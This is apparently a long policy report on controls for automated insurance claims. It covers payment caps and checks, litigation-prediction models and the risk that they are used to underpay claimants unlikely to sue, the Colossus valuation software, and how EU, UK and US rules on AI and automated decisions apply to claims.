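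The agent should send the payment system only a few fixed fields, such as the claim number, payee and amount. The payment system should use fixed rules to check them against records the agent can't change. If the claimant's letter contains new bank details, the agent should be able to report them but not save them. Datos Insights recommends asking what an agent may do, which systems it can access and when it must involve a person. An insurer can enforce the resulting limits by withholding access from the agent, which is much safer than telling the agent not to use it.

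### How much a fault can cost

The loss from wrong payments is

payments per day × share that are wrong × average error × days until someone notices

Suppose software makes 2,000 payments a day and 0.5% of them are $400 too high. The insurer then loses $4,000 a day on 10 wrong payments, or $56,000 if it takes 14 days to notice. If a single fault, such as a wrong figure in a price list, makes 20% of payments too high by the same amount, the insurer loses $160,000 a day, or $2.24 million in 14 days.

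A single error can affect many policies. The Illinois Department of Insurance found that Lemonade had miscalculated the premium refund on 27 of 115 cancelled pet policies (23.5%) because of an error in converting times to and from daylight saving time. The amounts were probably small, but the same kind of error in claims payments might involve larger sums.

Suppose the average correct payment is $600. The insurer normally pays out $1.2 million a day, and the 20% fault raises this to $1.36 million. A daily cap of $1.3 million would stop payments after about 1,912 had gone out, and about 382 of those would be wrong.

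| | 0.5% of payments wrong | 20% of payments wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed after 14 days | $56,000 | $2.24 million |
| Noticed after 2 days | $8,000 | $320,000 |
| Daily cap stops payments until a person finds the cause | $56,000, because the cap has no effect | About $153,000 |

The cap saves only about $7,000 on the first day. Most of its value comes from making somebody look for the cause. If the cap reset every morning and nobody looked, the insurer would still lose about $2.14 million in 14 days.

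Separate caps for each claim type stop faulty payments sooner. If all 400 faulty payments were for windscreens, which normally cost $300 each, windscreen payments would rise from $120,000 a day to $280,000, and a cap of $150,000 on that type would limit the loss to about $86,000. After a hailstorm, the same cap would stop valid payments when many drivers need them, so a manager must be available to raise it.

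A cap can't catch underpayments. If the fault made 20% of payments $400 too low, the daily total would fall to $1.04 million, and after 14 days claimants would be owed $2.24 million. The insurer therefore also needs an alarm for unusually low totals.

Random checks are needed to catch smaller faults. A fault that affects 2% of payments costs $16,000 a day, too little to reach the $1.3 million cap. If staff recheck 50 random payments a day, they have about a 64% chance of picking at least one affected payment on the first day and 87% within two days. Two days of that fault would cost $32,000, compared with $224,000 for 14 days. Allianz's dashboards, which compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes, could also help catch small faults if the outcomes don't come from the AI itself.

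The 0.5% error rate behind the $56,000 figure is an assumption. At 5%, scattered errors alone would cost $560,000 in 14 days.

### Waiting for payment

Every control that delays payment also delays honest claimants. If the insurer notices the 20% fault after two days, holding all payments for one day would halve the loss from $320,000 to $160,000, because the insurer could still cancel the second day's payments. But 2,000 people a day would wait an extra day, even when there was no fault. If 2% of payments involve new or changed bank details, holding only those would delay 40 people a day. That would do little about a faulty price list, for which caps and random checks are better suited.

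Delay is worst for people with few savings. Allianz Australia says fast payment helps families buy essential supplies after a disaster, and someone who has just lost a fridge full of food may not be able to refill it before the insurer pays.

Human approval of small claims need not take long. If a storm produced 5,000 food claims and each took two minutes to approve, a team of ten could finish the 167 hours of work in about two days. In two minutes, though, an employee can do little more than read the AI's summary. Spending the same money on 15-minute checks of randomly chosen files might find more faults, and the insurer could pay the other claimants at once.

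The law also limits how long an insurer can take. In Illinois, insurers must pay within 30 days of accepting liability. For the home claims that examiners reviewed there, payment more than 40 days after the insurer learned of the loss counted as an unreasonable delay. An insurer whose bot pays simple claims in seconds can still pay others late. The examiners found that Lemonade missed the 40-day limit on 11 of 107 paid home claims, and on 7 it was late in accepting or refusing liability or in paying.

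Deadlines this long leave plenty of time for a one-day bank check, so they don't justify skipping it, but they do matter if the claim has already taken 39 days. The payment system should show each claim's deadline and move urgent cases to the front of the queue. If a check can't finish in time, an employee should phone the claimant and try to complete the check that day.

### Asking claimants to return money

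An insurer might accept weak payment controls because it expects to recover overpayments later. That shifts the burden of its mistakes to the claimant. Suppose the driver of the damaged car receives $400 too much for the repair, pays the shop and spends the rest on rent. Eight months later, the insurer writes to demand the money back. She had no reason to doubt the amount, but she must now find $400 or spend hours gathering old invoices to dispute the demand. She may also fear that the insurer suspects her of fraud.

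With the 20% fault, the insurer would have to seek repayment from 5,600 people after 14 days of wrong payments. If it noticed the fault after two days, there would be 800 people, and with the daily cap about 382. Early detection therefore protects claimants as well as the insurer's money.

Insurers can object that the claimant was never entitled to the $400 and that other policyholders will pay for it. That is a good reason to recover large sums, money that went to a stranger's account, and overpayments the recipient must have noticed, but not small amounts that honest people have already spent. Writing off all the scattered errors in the example would cost $56,000 over 28,000 payments, or $2 per payment. Letters, phone calls and disputes would use up part of anything the insurer recovered. Bearing the loss also gives the insurer a reason to improve its controls.

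An insurer that overpays by mistake should set an amount below which it won't ask for the money back, and a short time limit for reclaiming larger amounts. Software should not send the demand or deduct the money from the claimant's next claim. Either step takes back part of a payment, so a person should make the decision as carefully as a decision to reduce a claim, explain the error and offer instalments. If the same fault also caused underpayments, the insurer should find and pay those claimants before reclaiming any overpayments.

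## What may an insurer do with a prediction that a claimant will sue?

An insurer that bases its offer on how hard a claimant is likely to fight can pay too little, even if it pays the right person promptly and into the right account. A prediction that the claimant will hire a lawyer or sue can help the insurer prepare for a dispute or avoid one, but it is not evidence of what her injury is worth. The insurer should therefore never use the prediction to lower an offer.

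### Three different predictions

| Prediction | Typical inputs | What the model learns from | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant will hire a lawyer | Reporting delay, type of injury, location, handlers' notes | Past claims in which somebody recorded a lawyer | Independent research on why people hire lawyers, but mainly vendors' figures on the models |
| The claimant will sue | Much the same | Past claims that became lawsuits | Small student projects with insurers' data |
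| How the suit will end, or what it will cost | Court filings, similar cases, the judge, the law firms | Judgments, dismissals and settlements | A large academic study of outcomes, but not of amounts |

Many claimants hire a lawyer and settle without suing, so a model that predicts whether a claimant will hire a lawyer overstates the likelihood of a lawsuit. Research can blur this distinction too. *Who's Likely to sue* (Wu, Calmasini and Xu, 2018) sets out to predict which claims on small business policies would lead to litigation, but also describes its target as whether a claimant would hire a lawyer.

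The training data are also flawed. Milliman's *How does attorney involvement impact workers' compensation claims* (2022) warns that claims systems often fail to record lawyers' involvement accurately. Milliman's software searched handlers' notes instead and found lawyers involved in 36% of claims with lost work time.

Notes can also reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict. In Lu, Chen and Barel's *Predicting Insurance Claim Litigation*, "attorney" was one of the two most important words in the notes and other text. If a handler wrote it after the claimant's lawyer called, the model was only detecting that the claimant already had a lawyer. An insurer should train the model only on information it had on the day it would have made the prediction.

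### How accurate the models are

Wu and colleagues used data from day 21 of each claim to predict litigation within two years. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random litigated claim above a random unlitigated one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The models of Wu and colleagues scored between 0.63 and 0.72, and those of Lu and colleagues scored between 0.68 and 0.70.

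Accuracy would be a misleading measure here. Only 14.4% of the 8,447 claimants in the second project litigated, so predicting that nobody would litigate was right 85.6% of the time. The models were right only 56% to 70% of the time, but they found many of the litigants. At least three-quarters of the people they flagged never litigated.

The scores can also be far too high. Wu and colleagues reported 165 claims with scores between 27% and 34%. At those rates, about 50 would have been litigated, but only 16 were, or about 10%. The researchers had balanced the training data for some models so that litigated claims were more common than in reality, which probably explains the gap.

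Commercial models with more data may do better than these student projects. Language models can also read the whole claim file, and Lieberthal and colleagues used one to rate litigation risk as low, medium or high. But they tested it on synthetic claims, so they could not check the ratings against whether real claimants sued.

The evidence on how lawsuits end is stronger. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) studied 102,721 cases from 12 US states. After each court filing, its model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only the record up to that point. The model was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but only about one document in twenty produced a probability that high.

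Injury suits should be among the easier cases to predict, because they are tort cases, which were the most predictable type. But extra filings did not make the forecasts more certain once the researchers adjusted for the length of the case. A claims manager who waits for a clearer forecast may therefore pay more legal fees without getting one.

Lera and colleagues did not predict amounts, which an insurer needs to set an offer. They also counted a dismissal as a loss unless the record mentioned a settlement, so some private settlements may appear as losses. Carrier Management reports that negotiation determines the insurer's financial outcome in 98 or 99 of every 100 litigated files. A model that predicts amounts would therefore learn mostly from settlements, which depend partly on what insurers were willing to offer.

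### What changes when a claimant hires a lawyer

Vendors' figures can overstate how much an insurer would save if fewer claimants hired lawyers. CLARA Analytics (2018), which sells claims software, found that the median workers' compensation claim cost $48,385 with a lawyer and $5,768 without one. It treated the $42,617 difference as the saving from each claim steered away from a lawyer. But people with worse injuries are more likely to hire lawyers, and their claims would cost more anyway.

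Savych and Neumark (2024), in *Unresolved Conflict in Workers' Compensation*, tried to isolate the lawyer's effect using more than 950,000 claims. They used two factors that make a worker more likely to hire a lawyer but should not otherwise change the benefits owed: a late first payment and a high rate of lawyer use among other workers in the area. They estimated that a lawyer raises a worker's benefits by $7,700 to $12,400. Their figure excludes some costs that the vendor's includes, but it suggests that lawyers cause much less than the full gap.

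Even this smaller amount may not be waste, because the study can't show whether lawyers win workers too much or workers without lawyers receive too little. If they receive too little, part of the insurer's saving would be benefits it owed.

The insurer also influences whether people hire lawyers. Among workers who waited more than 30 days for their first payment, 50% had a lawyer, compared with 29% of the others. Disputed claims take longer to pay, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. The Workers Compensation Research Institute's *Avoiding Litigation*, which surveyed injured workers, found that they were more likely to seek a lawyer if they believed the insurer had denied their claim, even if it later paid. Claims Journal's *Why Workers' Comp Claimants Hire Attorneys* (2012) reports that fear of losing a job doubled the likelihood of hiring a lawyer in Florida.

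An insurer that acts on a prediction can change whether it comes true. Suppose a model flags 100 claimants, of whom 40 would hire a lawyer under ordinary handling. If the insurer phones them all on the first day and only 20 then hire one, the model looks less accurate even though the calls worked. If handlers treat all 100 as opponents and 60 hire a lawyer, the model looks more accurate. To separate the model's accuracy from the effect of the calls, the insurer could phase in the calls in random order and compare similar claims with and without them.

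### The case for early prediction

Insurers and their suppliers argue that early prediction lets insurers settle valid claims before a misunderstanding becomes a dispute. *The Claims Moment of Truth* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a claim for a routine neck injury that waits in a general queue. Ninety days later, the claimant has a lawyer and the expected cost has more than tripled. Nielsen, who works for the software company Guidewire, recommends giving such claims to a senior handler and phoning the claimant within a day.

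A prompt, full offer can benefit the claimant as well. Suppose her claim is worth $20,000 and a lawyer would take a third of any settlement. If the lawyer recovers the full amount, the claimant keeps $13,333. A prompt offer of $20,000 would leave her $6,667 better off and spare both sides the dispute.

But an offer of $14,000 would also give her slightly more than she would keep after paying the lawyer. She might sensibly accept it, even though it is $6,000 less than the claim is worth. Her acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the offer was fair.

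CLARA Analytics reports that lawyer involvement fell from 13% to 4% at one customer. A before-and-after comparison at one company can't separate the model's effect from other changes, and the rate alone doesn't show whether claimants received what they were owed. An insurer should judge early contact by whether claimants receive a fair amount sooner, as well as by how many hire lawyers.

### Why the claimant least likely to sue gets the lowest offer

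Suppose the insurer knows that the claim is worth $20,000 and that a suit would add $15,000 to its costs. It considers offering $14,000. Assume for simplicity that the claimant either accepts or sues and wins in full. If q is the chance that she sues, the expected cost of the low offer is

(1 − q) × $14,000 + q × $35,000 = $14,000 + q × $21,000

A fair offer costs $20,000, so the low offer saves money when q is below 6,000 / 21,000, or 28.6%.

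| Chance of a suit | Expected cost of offering $14,000 | Compared with offering $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15,050 | Saves $4,950 |
| 10% | $16,100 | Saves $3,900 |
| 28.6% | About $20,000 | No difference |
| 50% | $24,500 | Loses $4,500 |

The prediction can give an insurer a reason to underpay that it didn't have before. Suppose that half of 1,000 such claimants would have a 10% chance of suing if offered $14,000, and the other half a 50% chance. The average chance is 30%, so an insurer that can't tell the two groups apart would lose money by making everyone the low offer. With an accurate model, it can offer $14,000 only to the 500 people who are less likely to sue. It then saves $1.95 million, while the 450 who accept lose a total of $2.7 million. The $750,000 difference pays for the 50 lawsuits.

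A more accurate model does less harm at most stages of a claim, but it could do more harm when it predicts whether a claimant will sue. In the data from Wu and colleagues, the model gave one group of claims scores of 41% to 49%, apparently too high for a low offer to be profitable, but only 12% led to litigation. Correcting the scores would have removed those claimants' accidental protection. Only the top-scoring tenth of claims had a litigation rate above 28.6%. These claimants were not responding to $14,000 offers, so the figures only illustrate how many claimants an insurer might consider safe to underpay.

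A low chance of suing is often unrelated to the strength of the claim. The claimant may need money immediately, distrust lawyers or not know that she can dispute the offer. In Savych and Neumark's study, 26% of rural workers had a lawyer, compared with 35% of metropolitan workers. An insurer that matched its offers to each claimant's chance of suing could unintentionally pay rural workers less for the same injuries.

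The formula leaves out that claimants negotiate and sometimes lose. If the evidence gives this claimant a 20% chance of losing, the insurer can reasonably value the claim at $16,000. But it should apply the same reduction to someone with the same evidence who would never sue. An insurer can consider how a court would probably decide when it values a claim, but it should not consider how likely the claimant is to go to court.

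The prospect of extra damages for bad faith would make a low offer less attractive. If those damages raised the expected added cost of a suit from $15,000 to $55,000, the threshold would fall from 28.6% to 9.8%, but the people least likely to sue would still be below it.

### Which uses are defensible?

The uses below run from the most defensible to the most doubtful.

| Use | Possible effect on the claimant | Safeguard |
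|---|---|---|
| Setting reserves | None, unless the reserve influences the offer | Hide the reserve from whoever sets the offer |
| Assigning an experienced handler | Better service for people likely to sue | Give equally complex claims from quieter people the same service |
| Early contact | Faster answers, or pressure to settle too soon | Call every injured claimant, and never discourage her from getting legal advice |
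| Choosing the insurer's lawyer | A quicker settlement, or tactics meant to exhaust her | Tell the lawyer to settle valid claims at their value |
| Setting the offer | Less money for the same loss | Never go below the independent valuation |

An early call can harm a claimant if the handler uses it to get her signature before she knows how serious her injury is. The handler should explain what the insurer still needs, when it expects to decide and what the claimant can do if she disagrees.

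The insurer may sometimes offer more than the valuation to avoid a suit. Paying $22,000 on the $20,000 claim would cost $13,000 less than losing a suit. A claimant with the same injury who seemed less likely to sue would receive only $20,000, but that is still what her claim is worth. Managers should limit such payments, because other policyholders pay for them and because the payments may encourage weak threats to sue.

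### Colossus

The dispute over software's role in injury offers predates modern AI. Colossus, which grew out of a system built for an Australian government insurer in 1988, values injuries but doesn't predict lawsuits. A handler enters the injuries, treatment and prognosis. About 10,000 rules turn these into severity points, and a curve converts the points into a dollar range for general damages, such as pain and suffering. The handler enters medical bills and lost wages separately. The insurer "tunes" the software by adjusting the curve to reflect its recent settlements.

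Allstate introduced Colossus in 1995 and 1996 and eventually used it on about half of its motor injury claims. State regulators began a joint examination in 2009, and the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) includes the agreement that ended the examination. Examiners studied over a million pages and data on nearly two million claims. They did not identify "institutional issues involving underpayment of claims", but they reviewed no individual claim files.

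They criticized how the software was managed. CLM, a claims industry publication, reports that regional managers had too much freedom to tune it. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2010), the software did not always reflect regional differences or recent settlements, although a regulator said there was nothing wrong with the concept.

Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states, according to Insurance Journal. The money was for training examiners to monitor claims software, not for claimants. Allstate also promised to audit the tuning of its claims software, Colossus, to tell claimants that it might use the software, and not to reward handlers for settling above or below the software's figure. It neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

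In *Low Ball*, Romano and Hunter (2012) called the examination flawed. Mark Romano, who was Allstate's leading Colossus expert before joining the Consumer Federation of America, says the examiners never contacted him. The report describes how an insurer could cut every recommendation by a fixed percentage, leave jury verdicts out of the tuning data or have handlers enter milder injuries. It also cites court documents in which the software's seller advertised average savings of 19.8%.

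Romano knew the system well, but he was also campaigning for tighter regulation. The advertised savings don't prove underpayment, since some earlier settlements may have been too generous. The regulators' examination doesn't rule it out either, because nobody compared individual injuries with what Allstate paid for them.

Even the agreed tuning process could gradually lower the software's values. It generally adjusts the curve if total payments fall below 98% of the recommendations. If handlers settled at 95% of the recommendation in every round, and the insurer retuned to match, a recommendation of $10,000 would fall to about $7,740 after five rounds. Rising wages and medical costs could hide the decline. Settlements with people who were unlikely to fight would also lower the values for everyone else.

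### Claims optimization

Colossus applies the same curve to everyone in a region. Consumer advocates use "claims optimization" to mean a more personal method, in which an insurer estimates the lowest offer a particular claimant will accept. In *Big Data, Insurance Pricing & Claims Settlement*, a presentation for the Center for Economic Justice, Birnbaum (2019) warned that insurers could do this with personal data and instant offers. He argued that such methods are opaque and could penalise the most vulnerable people. It is unclear how many insurers use them.

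The earlier formula can show how such a system would work. Suppose every $1,000 cut from a $20,000 offer raises the chance of a suit by 3 percentage points for one claimant, 5 for another and 7 for a third. If r is the cut in thousands of dollars and k is the increase in that chance per $1,000, written as a decimal, the expected cost in thousands is

20 − r + k × r × (r + 15)

The cut that costs the insurer least is (1/k − 15) / 2, or zero if that is negative. The system would therefore offer the three claimants about $10,800, $17,500 and $20,000 for the same injury.

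Insurance regulators have faced a similar question about price optimization, in which an insurer charges some customers higher premiums because they are less likely to leave. The law firm Carlton Fields counted 19 states that had issued bulletins on the practice. California's insurance department called any use of it in setting premiums unfairly discriminatory, although later bulletins from other states were more cautious. These bulletins don't settle what an insurer may do with claims, but the objection is stronger for claims because a claimant can't switch insurers after the accident the way a customer can when quoted a high premium.

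### Bad faith and access to the model

US law already prohibits some of this conduct. Property Insurance Coverage Law (2021) lists forcing policyholders to sue by offering much less than they eventually recover as an unfair claims practice. An Oregon statute treats a substantial increase in claimants' lawsuits against an insurer as evidence that it routinely refuses claims without just cause.

Both tests depend on people suing. An insurer that made low offers only to people unlikely to sue might face few lawsuits and so attract little attention. Regulators therefore also need to compare offers with the value of the claims, including claims that settled without a lawsuit.

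Plaintiff Magazine's *Negotiating the insurance bad faith case* lists three common grounds for a bad-faith suit: refusing a reasonable settlement, refusing to defend a policyholder, and unreasonably refusing or delaying the policyholder's own claim. The first ground can arise even if the injured person is not the insurer's customer. An insurer that rejects a settlement may leave its policyholder facing a judgment above the policy limit (For The Defense, 2020).

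Suppose a driver has $50,000 of cover and the person he injured offers to settle for that amount. The insurer refuses because its model predicts that she won't sue. She sues, and a jury awards her $200,000. The driver may now owe the remaining $150,000, and the model's score in the claim file could help him prove that his insurer took that risk because of the prediction.

In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers at Cohen Ziffer advise policyholders to seek AI training data during discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence. They argue that software designed to optimise payouts may support a claim of bad faith. This is one side's legal advice, not a court ruling, but courts have made insurers explain their tools before, for example in the health denial suits.

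Discovery can reveal a great deal, as earlier litigation over Colossus shows. Romano and Hunter report that *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation* produced millions of pages of documents, which included details of the advertised savings, and that class members received over $400 million in settlement.

Insurers may argue that a litigation forecast is confidential because it was prepared for a lawsuit. That argument is reasonable for a defence lawyer's analysis of a particular suit and weaker for a score that software calculates for every claim on the first day, especially if handlers use it to set offers. Insurers also have a fair interest in protecting trade secrets, but a court could limit who sees the source code and still require the insurer to disclose the model's purpose, the claimant's score and how staff used it.

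### Keeping the prediction out of the offer

For the $20,000 claim, a handler should value the injury from the medical records, lost wages and evidence of fault before anyone involved in the offer sees a litigation score. The handler should record a figure or range with reasons, and the system should lock it. The handler may later change it because of new evidence, such as a scan showing a full recovery, but not because the claimant is unlikely to sue.

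Valuation software needs the same separation, but removing the litigation score is not enough if the software was trained on settlements in which people without lawyers accepted too little. The insurer should compare the software's values with jury verdicts and with settlements for similar injuries in which the claimant had a lawyer. Both types of case are unusual, so neither is a perfect standard, but the comparison can reveal values that are far too low.

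Access to the score should depend on a person's job. Reserving staff and the manager who chooses defence lawyers may need it, but the handler who makes the offer doesn't. Hiding the score from the handler may not be enough, because they can infer it from an unusually high reserve or from working in a team that receives only claims likely to lead to a lawsuit. Such a team should also receive complex claims from people with low scores, so that a claim's assignment to the team doesn't reveal its score.

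The system should log who viewed a score, when and why, along with every change to the valuation or offer. If a handler looks up a score at 10:00 and cuts the offer from $20,000 to $14,000 at 10:05, an auditor should ask what new evidence justified the cut. The log won't capture a verbal hint, so the insurer also needs to check the offers.

Reviewers could re-value 200 settled claims from the claimants rated least likely to sue and 200 from those rated most likely, without seeing the ratings or the original valuations. Suppose the first group had received an average of 82% of the reviewers' values and the second group 96%. On a $20,000 claim, that difference is $2,800. Unless the reviewers missed something that explains it, the insurer should find the cause and pay the people it underpaid. This check would also catch handlers who make their own guesses about who will fight and offer the others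 less, as some did before insurers had models.

As with denials, a named person should have the authority to pay the full valuation without further approval. Managers should not set targets for reducing the number of claimants with lawyers, because handlers could meet them by discouraging people from getting legal advice.

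## What do regulators require across the whole claims process?

Few rules specify at which stage of a claim a person must decide. An insurer that hides litigation scores from the handlers who make offers is doing more than most regulators require. The binding rules mostly cover how the insurer treats the claimant, such as answering promptly and giving reasons for a refusal, or how it uses the claimant's personal data. Regulators set out detailed expectations about AI mainly in guidance. The law most clearly requires a human decision for refusals of health care in the US and, in Europe, for significant decisions that software would otherwise make alone.

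### Claims and the EU AI Act's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The only insurance-specific entry on its high-risk list covers systems used for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. These systems help an insurer decide whether to sell someone a policy and at what price. The entry does not mention claims, and it does not cover motor or home insurance.

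EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) interprets the list the same way. Insurance systems that the Act neither prohibits nor lists remain subject to existing insurance law, with a few additions, such as telling customers when they are dealing with an AI system and promoting staff's knowledge of AI.

The text doesn't classify all insurance fraud detection as high-risk, although this is a common claim. The nearest entry on the high-risk list covers credit scoring and expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Under another provision, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which fraud scores do. But that provision only stops the provider of a listed system from claiming an exemption, and adds nothing to the list.

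Some claims tools could still be high-risk for reasons unrelated to insurance:

- Software that infers a caller's emotions or intentions from her voice may count as emotion recognition, which is on the list.
- Software that assigns work according to employees' individual behaviour, or evaluates their performance, falls under the entry on employment. A scheduler that sends each fraud alert to the analyst most likely to judge it correctly might qualify.
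- A company that decides who is eligible for essential public benefits, including health care, on behalf of a public authority may fall under the entry on public services.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on listed systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The date in force matters to an insurer that prices life or health cover with AI, but it does not affect a claims tool that is not on the list.

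Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, while remaining aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Insurers could apply the same requirements to claims models that the Act doesn't cover. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, though, since people in the studies that Green reviewed still showed the bias after training. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

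### EIOPA's Opinion on the remaining systems

EIOPA wrote its Opinion for national supervisors, to explain how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk. The Opinion creates no new requirements, but insurers can expect supervisors to follow it. EIOPA plans to look at supervisors' practices in 2027, two years after publication.

EIOPA says an insurer should first assess how much each system could affect customers and the company. The criteria for customers include the amount and sensitivity of the data, the number of people affected, whether any are vulnerable, how far the system acts by itself, and whether it could discriminate. EIOPA also gives weight to compulsory insurance. For the company, the criteria include its finances, legal obligations, reputation and ability to keep operating.

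The insurer then chooses controls in proportion to the result. Software that reads the date on a repair invoice would need little more than basic checks. A fraud score for motor claims would need much stronger controls because it can delay payment to thousands of people under compulsory insurance, even though no customer sees it. EIOPA's criteria do not include whether an error can be undone or whether anyone is likely to notice it. Insurers should add both, since they are a large part of why a fraud flag is more dangerous than a low repair estimate.

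EIOPA accepts that nobody can fully explain how some systems that process images, video or text reach their output. If no suitable alternative exists, the insurer may compensate with other measures, such as better data governance or more human oversight. Human oversight works reasonably well for a damage estimate, because an appraiser can compare it with the car, but less well for an opaque fraud score. A handler who sees only "87 out of 100" can't check the reasoning and may trust the number anyway.

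More human oversight makes up for weak explainability only if reviewers catch errors. EIOPA asks insurers to train staff so that oversight is effective, but doesn't ask them to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Most of its guidance on human oversight divides responsibility among the board, compliance staff, auditors, data protection officers and actuaries. The guidance doesn't require a person to decide any particular kind of claim.

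If an AI system influenced a decision that materially affected a customer, EIOPA expects the insurer to explain how in simple language when the customer asks. It also expects an accessible complaints procedure, though an insurer's ordinary one is normally enough.

One legal basis for the Opinion is weaker for claims than for sales. EIOPA relies partly on the Insurance Distribution Directive, which requires insurance distributors to act honestly, fairly and in customers' best interests. But the directive's definition of distribution excludes the professional management of an insurer's claims. National contract law and rules for particular types of insurance therefore matter more for claims. For example, EU law gives a motor insurer three months to answer an injured person's claim with a reasoned offer or reply.

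### What insurers and actuaries said about the Opinion

The trade association Insurance Europe (2025) objected to the draft in May 2025. It feared that supervisors would treat the guidance as binding, and that some insurers would answer to one authority under the AI Act and another under insurance law. It also wanted clearer distinctions between internal and customer-facing systems, and between companies that build AI and those that only use it.

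The final Opinion says it sets no new requirements, and it treats purely internal use as a reason for lighter controls. Neither point removes the risk of having two supervisors. In claims, the most harmful systems are often internal, so the distinction between internal and customer-facing tools needs care. EIOPA handles this by treating a system as internal only if it plays no part in decisions that directly affect customers.

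In the Actuarial Association of Europe's *AAE Note on EIOPA’s Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), a working group of actuaries mostly welcomed the final Opinion. The group asked supervisors to consider a system's effect on customers as well as the insurer's size and complexity. It also wanted confirmation that generalised linear models, statistical methods that insurers have used for decades, are not AI.

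That request could matter for claims, because a simple fraud score may be such a model. Excluding it from the definition would reduce the insurer's paperwork but not the delay for an honest claimant it wrongly flagged. EIOPA partly addresses this by noting that insurance law requires proportionate controls on mathematical models whether or not they count as AI. US state regulators, by contrast, have kept these models in their questionnaire for insurers.

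### When a fraud score is itself the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whether or not a tool counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An insurer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the insurer relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

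A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an insurer to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a handler click "approve". The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

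The court was concerned about a gap in protection because the bank, which made the final decision, couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, denied having made a decision. A claimant could face the same problem when an insurer buys fraud scores from an outside company. Suppose the insurer's handlers hold payment on 97 of every 100 claims that score above 80, usually after looking only at the score. The vendor's score would then largely determine whether payment is held.

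The case concerned credit, so applying the ruling to insurance fraud is an inference. The effect on the claimant must also be significant. Refusing her claim would clearly qualify, and holding her injury payment for 60 days probably would, but a one-day pause to check a reused photograph probably would not. If the insurer builds the score itself, it cannot shift responsibility to another company, and the question is whether its handlers really make the decision.

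European data protection authorities say that a person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Evidence that a handler meets this standard includes whether they opened the original documents, had time to read them and could release the payment without a supervisor's permission. This is better evidence than override rates or how often handlers agree with the score, neither of which can settle the question.

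Full automation would be especially hard to justify for the driver with the sore neck. She has no contract with the other driver's insurer, so the contract exception does not obviously cover her. Her medical records also fall under stricter rules, which require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The insurer would have a better chance of lawfully automating payment for the bumper, because that would require no health data and paying her in full would do her little harm.

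German law allows something close to approve-only automation. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers decide claims automatically when they grant the request. Insurers may also automate decisions that apply binding fee scales for medical treatment, as long as a patient who doesn't receive the full amount can have a person look at the case.

The GDPR also gives people access to their data and, for decisions covered by Article 22, to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a company must clearly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests. An insurer therefore can't refuse every question about a fraud score by saying the model is confidential. The same reasoning could apply to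 a litigation score if software used it to set the offer.

### The UK's rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, when the Act's main data protection changes took effect, companies have been able to make significant decisions by software alone in more situations. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a nominal signature does not exempt a decision from these rules.

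Stricter limits remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, including health data. An insurer therefore has considerable freedom to automate payment for a damaged bumper, but it needs explicit consent or a specific legal ground to let software alone decide a neck injury claim from the same accident.

Claims-handling rules apply however the insurer reaches its decision. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly, help policyholders to claim, keep them informed and not reject claims unreasonably. Its Consumer Duty also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. For example, an insurer that knows its photo estimates often miss hidden damage would find it hard to argue that the resulting underpayments were unforeseeable.

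Since 2017 every insurance contract in the UK has contained an implied term that the insurer will pay valid claims within a reasonable time, including time to investigate. An insurer that breaks this term may owe damages on top of the claim. It can defend a delay by showing that it had reasonable grounds for disputing the claim, but a fraud score alone is unlikely to be enough. Most of these protections belong to policyholders, so an injured third party relies more on the rule that motor insurers must respond to a claim within three months.

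### The NAIC's bulletin and its questionnaire

In the US, the NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI states that existing laws, including those on unfair claims settlement, apply to decisions made with AI. It also calls for each insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI systems. About half the states had adopted the bulletin by 2025. In April 2026, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) described regulators as having reached the implementation phase.

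The programme should also cover software the insurer buys. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook*, written by the head of a company that sells claims software, lists vendor checks, audit rights, continuing monitoring and cooperation with regulators among the topics the bulletin raises. In a bulletin of this kind, a regulator explains how it will apply the law, while the penalties come from the underlying statutes.

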